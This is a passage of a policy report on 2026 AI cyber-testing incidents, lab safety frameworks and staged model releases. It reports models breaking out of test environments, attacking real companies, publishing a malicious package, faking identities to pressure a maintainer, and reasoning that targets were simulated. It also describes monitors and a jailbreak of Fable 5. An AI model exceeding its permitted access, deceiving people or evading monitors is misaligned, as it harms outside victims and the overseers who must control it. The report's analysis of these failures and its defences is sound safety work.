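| Irregular | OpenAI models | A faulty set-up left the internet open | One website | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; OpenAI published on 4 August |
| Irregular | A Meta model | An error in the test environment | One company | Meta confirmed it in August |
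| Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A faulty set-up left the internet open | Outside organisations | It dates from January; Anthropic found it in August and published on 9 September |
| Irregular | Google's Gemini | A faulty set-up left the internet open | Three companies | It dates from May; Irregular told developers in late July; Google confirmed it on 18 September |

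In OpenAI's own test, several models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated environment and then entered Hugging Face's working systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The email security company Paubox identifies the test as the ExploitGym benchmark and reports that the models had picked out Hugging Face as a likely source of information about it, which suggests they attacked the company to get help with the test.

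OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In July Anthropic reported that the model had taken credentials and reached several hundred rows of data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that check new packages. The model then used one company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. The internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

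Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident while collecting files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, without finding another case as serious. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Anthropic's scan is evidence that its own models have no serious undiscovered cases, but it did not cover other companies' models and relied on Claude to recognise the problem.

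In an incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents being tested dealt with real people. AISI had run seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It reported that in ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

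Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The difference is probably not due to chance alone, but the runs were not independent. According to OpenAI (2026), in that one run GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Without the token, it might not have taken such actions.

Google's case resembles Anthropic's first one. Gemini was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real one, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). A Google executive quoted in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) said the model had guessed credentials for websites "it thought were part of the test". It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*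 (Kerns, 2026) reported that it had taken no information. Less is public about Meta's incident, which CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Sabin links this incident to Irregular's tests too.

The longest delays were between the incidents and their discovery. AISI published within a week of finding its incident. Anthropic did the same with its first three, and OpenAI with the two that outside testers had reported to it. Anthropic took at least nine days to publish its fourth. Google confirmed its incidents around seven weeks after Irregular's warning, and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

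### Why the boundaries failed

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It told the agents which networks they could attack and named some systems they could not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

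Irregular's tests had internet access by mistake. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, which Anthropic also believed. The company blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. An error at one supplier affected several developers, which is a disadvantage of having so few specialist testers. Simple checks would have helped, such as testing every route to the internet before starting and making sure no fictional company shared a name with a real one.

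In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

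The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in only about 1% of its steps. So the model could recognise signs of a real system, but seldom did so during the task.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with the evidence changed. When it added stronger signs of a real target just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about as often as before. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model stopped using that route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated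 way to do the same thing.

These replays are better evidence than the model's own explanations, but they start partway through a run in which the model has already misbehaved, and another model simulates some of the responses. They also don't establish whether Mythos 5 was deceiving anyone. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of its bias, and its tools for examining the model's internals gave only weak evidence on the question.

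AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. It also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models. In September, AISI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

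The other three models in Anthropic's incidents did not all fail in the same way. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The internal research model stopped by itself but carried on in most replays, so it may have stopped by luck.

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so isolation is the first thing to fix. Better-behaved models would still matter when isolation fails, as it did when OpenAI's models found a way out of their test environment.

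### What the testers changed

On the day it found the incident, the AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped all related tests and cut internal access to its most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its work.

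The first change was tighter control of internet access. AISI extended the detailed network controls it already used in other tests to its cyber ranges. Internet access used to be standard for this kind of work, but staff now have to justify it for each test.

The second was real-time monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. In July, AISI's general security systems raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began. Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

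The third was test design. AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, limits in advance what the model could do, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. This last check removes one possible reason for models to take forbidden routes. It is harder for the most difficult ranges, where the designers may not know of any solution.

AISI described this work as a first phase, and "most" means that some tests were still on hold. It had also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour and arrange an independent review by METR. Its blog had listed no results from either by 26 October. The search matters because AISI had previously run tests with open internet access and without monitoring designed to catch such behaviour.

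Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks, along with its own cyber tests and some of its riskier training, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reported at the start of September that outside testing had resumed. Testing partners must now meet security requirements before running an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

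In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what they would do on the real internet.

### The American guidance

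In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI) published voluntary joint guidance on test environments. Johnson describes it as the most detailed federal advice on the subject. The agencies advise companies to secure every layer of a test, including the software around the model, the machine it runs on and the wider network. They also recommend monitoring from outside the test environment and searching for anything an agent may have left behind to help itself or other agents later. That advice would have been useful in AISI's incident, where agents reused one another's accounts.

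The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier that month that developers mostly did this because people cannot read so much data. Anthropic's results support this caution. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic's monitors that block actions did catch the behaviour. Human reviewers could still check a sample of the data and decide whether to approve any action that would reach outside the test.

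The guidance also asks companies to decide in advance when they will shut down a model or a test, to let independent auditors examine their controls, and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart. A rule for stopping is particularly useful when a launch date is close, because staff would otherwise have to argue for a delay during an incident. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

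### Who is responsible to the victim?

Neither the developer nor the tester can give permission to enter somebody else's computer, although the developer can let the tester attack its model and the tester can let the model attack a simulated network. Their contract can settle which of them pays for a mistake, but it does not bind the victim, because the victim did not sign it.

The published terms of access agreements mainly cover access, confidentiality and publication. After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test, and to set clearer rules on who informs whom. This suggests that those terms needed work. Anthropic decided to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible attitude for preventing further incidents,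 but it does not settle who is liable for past ones.

Criminal law fits these cases poorly. The basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A model is not a person in law, and the staff at Irregular and Anthropic thought their tests were isolated. AISI's staff knew that their agents had internet access, but meant them to attack only the simulated network. Prosecution seems unlikely on these facts, but would be more plausible if a tester saw an agent attacking a real company and let it continue.

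A victim could sue for negligence without proving intent, but would have to show that the tester or developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable loss. Such a claim is easier to make for an incident after July 2026, because every tester now knows that an agent with internet access may attack outsiders. The victim may still recover little, because much of the cost of a break-in comes from investigating it, and courts in both countries often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses. AISI is a government body, but it has no general immunity from such claims, since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue the British government for the negligence of its staff.

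No general rule in either country clearly requires a tester to tell the victim. Where AI laws require incident reports, the reports go to governments. European and British data protection law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, and sometimes to tell the people concerned. But that duty normally falls on the organisation that held the data, which cannot report a break-in it hasn't noticed. A tester whose agent copied personal data might also have duties, depending on whether the law treats the tester as responsible for the copy.

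The organisations involved divided the task of notifying those affected differently each time. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims the following Monday, but by the end of that week there was one it had still not reached. Google contacted the companies whose systems Gemini had entered. AISI told GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to warn the users the agent had approached. OpenAI learned of its model's part in AISI's incident only on 3 August, six days after AISI had found it and one day before the public did.

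When a test harms a real system, the developer needs to know early because other testers may be running the same model in a similar set-up. The victim needs to know even more urgently, so that it can change stolen passwords and look for damage. An access agreement could make one party responsible for warning victims within a day of identifying them, and require the other to hand over the evidence. The tester is usually the better choice to give the warning because it holds the network records. The developer should have the right to warn victims itself if the tester delays.

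### Is the internet worth the risk?

Offline tests are less realistic. An agent that can't download a tool or look up a manual may fail where a real attacker would succeed, so its score may be too low. But testers can supply much of what an agent needs from local copies, or allow downloads from approved sites and block everything else. Anthropic already ran most of its cyber tests without the internet.

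Open access can also make a score less accurate by letting a model search for the test's answers, as OpenAI's models apparently did at Hugging Face. A sealed test is more accurate in that respect.

The risk of harm in AISI's test was not small. If each Mythos 5 run had an independent 9-in-43 chance of an action outside the test, the chance of at least one such action in a typical batch of ten runs would be

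1 − (34/43)¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

The figure could be much lower on a test with clearer instructions, and most of the actions did little or no damage. But no one had asked the people at risk for their consent, and a tester cannot know in advance which run will do serious damage.

Instructions alone would not make open access safe. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to attack, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since then. Some of these runs lasted more than a day, so a warning at the start could easily lose its effect. AISI (2026) rightly concludes that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

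A sealed test can't show directly whether a model would deceive a real person. AISI learned that a model would do so because the model could reach a real maintainer. In a simulation, a model that writes "this is not real" may be right, which makes its misconduct harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, since models also wrote this when they were wrong. Testers could learn more by recruiting volunteers to play the maintainers inside a closed network. The test would be less natural because the volunteers would know that an agent might try to deceive them, but they would have agreed to take part.

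## Do test results change which models are released, and to whom?

Developers restricted or delayed several models in 2026 because of test results, but the results they cited were mostly their own. Outsiders tested some of the same models before release, but there is no public evidence that their results changed a decision. An outside finding appears to have led to one model's withdrawal from the market about three days after its launch. The US government also influenced who received new models, in one case before it had tested the model itself.

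### The developers' thresholds

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities need stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for these threats are hard to set and test.

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The description of OpenAI's High level comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

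| Developer | Cyber threshold | What the threshold triggers | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could help with complex intrusions or zero-day exploits | Safeguards before release | An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards |
| OpenAI | Critical: the model could attack hardened targets without human help | Safeguards during development as well | The same group |
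| Google | "Cyber uplift level 1": enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Protection of the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and a safety case (a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before outside release | An internal governance body |
| Anthropic | None in this policy | Nothing specific to cyberattacks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

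Anthropic's cyber tiers are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. Its announcement of the framework describes the tiers only in general terms. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a risk tier for cyber offence and a section on advice from outside experts.

None of the three frameworks in the table requires the company to act on an outside test result. Google may consider outside evaluations when it analyses a model further, and its early-warning thresholds can draw on expert opinion. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report either if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Anthropic's policy would not require any action because of a high score on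 an AISI range alone. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, and the same criticism applies to the other two frameworks.

Google's framework also lets the company conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges and refused none of the tasks, so Google could use this reasoning to justify weaker safeguards for any of its own models with similar ability. That would be logical for one company, but if every developer reasoned this way, safeguards would fall to the level of the least careful developer's.

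Test results led OpenAI to restrict internal work on its Astra model. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model for risky actions in training, testing and other uses as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needed.

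OpenAI took these expensive steps before the outside tests it had planned with government agencies and safety organisations. AISI's later results on Zero Energy supported the decision but cannot have caused it. The thresholds may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

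Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's own tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. "Based on these findings", Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, for defensive work.

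Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model's cyber abilities, and Anthropic included their results in its overall risk assessment. So outside testing came before the release, though not necessarily before the decision to restrict it. The card mentions no outside result that changed the release plan.

Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* on the forum LessWrong, a critic took this to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic could have been responding to a specific threat outside the policy's main concerns. The reply is fair, but it also means Anthropic could have lifted the restriction without breaking the policy.

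The selected partners joined Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, they included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that it invited about 150 more in June.

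### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. According to their shared system card, Claude Fable 5 is for everyone and blocks high-risk cyber and biology tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for trusted partners. If Fable 5's filters detect a risky request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

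Outside testers attacked these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic said the organisations it had engaged found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, though AISI had made some progress. Anthropic went ahead with the release, and there is no public evidence that AISI's work changed the filters.

About three days later, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) links the withdrawal to a jailbreak finding involving Amazon researchers, after which the US Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic disputed the order but had to comply, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a five-level scale for rating cyber jailbreaks and a programme for researchers to report them.

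If that account is right, it is the clearest case in 2026 of an outside finding changing who could use a model. But ThreatCluster is only a news aggregator, and CNBC gave the reason only as "national security concerns". The finding was about the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities, and it changed access because the government used a legal power that ordinary testers lack.

### GPT-5.6

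OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready while Anthropic's models were still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

The preview began the next day with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI used milder wording in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that it had told the government which partners were taking part and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases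 GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

OpenAI had placed the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some of the parts needed for an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. Outside experts had tried to break its safeguards before the preview and were due to continue during it.

The government had seen a preview of the model's capabilities but had not completed a test, and it wanted the limited release so that it could test the model before more people used it. It has not published what it found in those 13 days, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials cleared the model based on test results or simply stopped objecting.

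Outside testing may still influence decisions in ways the public cannot see. A developer may act more carefully because it expects AISI to find a problem, and testers who break a safeguard give the company something specific to fix. A developer could show whether outside tests affect its releases by recording its provisional decision before receiving the testers' report, then publishing it with the final one. If the two never differed over many releases, the tests probably had little effect on who got the models.

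### Who chooses the trusted partners?

On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new frontier models. The story cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. This would leave the future uncertain for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its cybersecurity model.

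A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, that companies take part in tests and meetings voluntarily, and that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely. The first claim may be literally true, because approving customers is different from approving a release. But a company does not fully control how widely it releases a model if officials can remove names from its customer list, as Altman's message to staff suggested.

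It is less certain that this became a general rule. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that both companies' partner lists now required approval, but the CNBC story relied on one anonymous person for that claim. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5.1, which suggests that officials still had some influence over the list.

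Executive Order 14409 rules out a mandatory licence under its testing provisions, but the government's role in choosing partners can have a similar effect. Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer that wants a staged release draws up its list of partners with the government. If officials object to a name, the developer can drop it or dispute the objection and delay the launch. Defying the government is risky because it can impose export controls, as OpenAI had just seen when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. An organisation left off the list may never learn whether the developer or the government excluded it.

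The government has published no criteria for choosing partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in October. Without criteria, officials could favour political allies, or exclude a company for good reasons and be unable to prove it. The Federation wants criteria based on an organisation's function. Even a small group that maintains a widely used web server could then qualify, because so many systems depend on its work.

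### Is the head start worth its costs?

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that restricting access to the model sounded necessary. The case for doing so is strongest for shared software, because if Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw before attackers find it, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organisations that never had access to the model.

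Several Glasswing partners reported gains. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Both assessments come from organisations that Anthropic chose, and Palo Alto Networks also credited OpenAI's models.

A head start also has to be long enough for defenders to fix the flaws they find. Glasswing's first members had nine weeks before Fable 5 came out, and GPT-5.6's partners had 13 days before the general release. Both periods are shorter than the 90 days that researchers commonly give software makers to fix a flaw before publishing it. Thirteen days was enough to begin a search, but probably too short to repair many difficult flaws. The public versions had safeguards, so defenders kept some of their advantage after launch.

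They lose much more of it when an open-weight model catches up. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, and K3.1 Pro's weights became public about seven months after Glasswing began. Organisations that joined in June had about two months less. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report of that name, complained that Mythos 5 was still invitation-only while equally capable open models such as GLM-5.3 were freely available. The claim of equal capability was doubtful in August, because a month earlier AISI had found GLM-5.3's predecessor only about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. But by December, K3.1 Pro had made the complaint much stronger.

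Unequal access matters most for organisations' own networks. A flaw in how a hospital has set up its network remains until somebody examines that network, even if Apple has fixed the flaws in its own software. Such networks may resemble the weakly defended ones that models first learned to attack, but Glasswing's named launch partners were mostly large technology companies. OpenAI objected to the GPT-5.6 process partly because it kept the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad.

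The chosen companies may also gain a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike could improve its products with a model that a smaller competitor could not use, and JPMorganChase could secure its systems before other banks. Anthropic limited this advantage by allowing partners to use Mythos Preview only for defence. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to its partners as a general-purpose model, including through its programming tool Codex. They could therefore use it to get ahead of competitors in ordinary business, but only for 13 days.

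Developers can reduce these drawbacks by giving verified defenders more freedom than other users. According to Claw Times, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has three levels: the ordinary model, a version with more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and a more permissive version for those who protect critical infrastructure. With its September release, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted users but built the model's abilities into Claude Security, a product for all its Claude Enterprise customers. Claude Security reaches many more defenders than a list of partners would, but only those who can pay for it.

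Staged release seems worthwhile for a few months when a model is far ahead of anything attackers can get, especially if maintainers of shared software receive access first. A short preview for a few unnamed customers seems less worthwhile, because it gives them an advantage but little time to repair anything. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, denying defenders access does more harm than good, because attackers can use the open-weight model instead.
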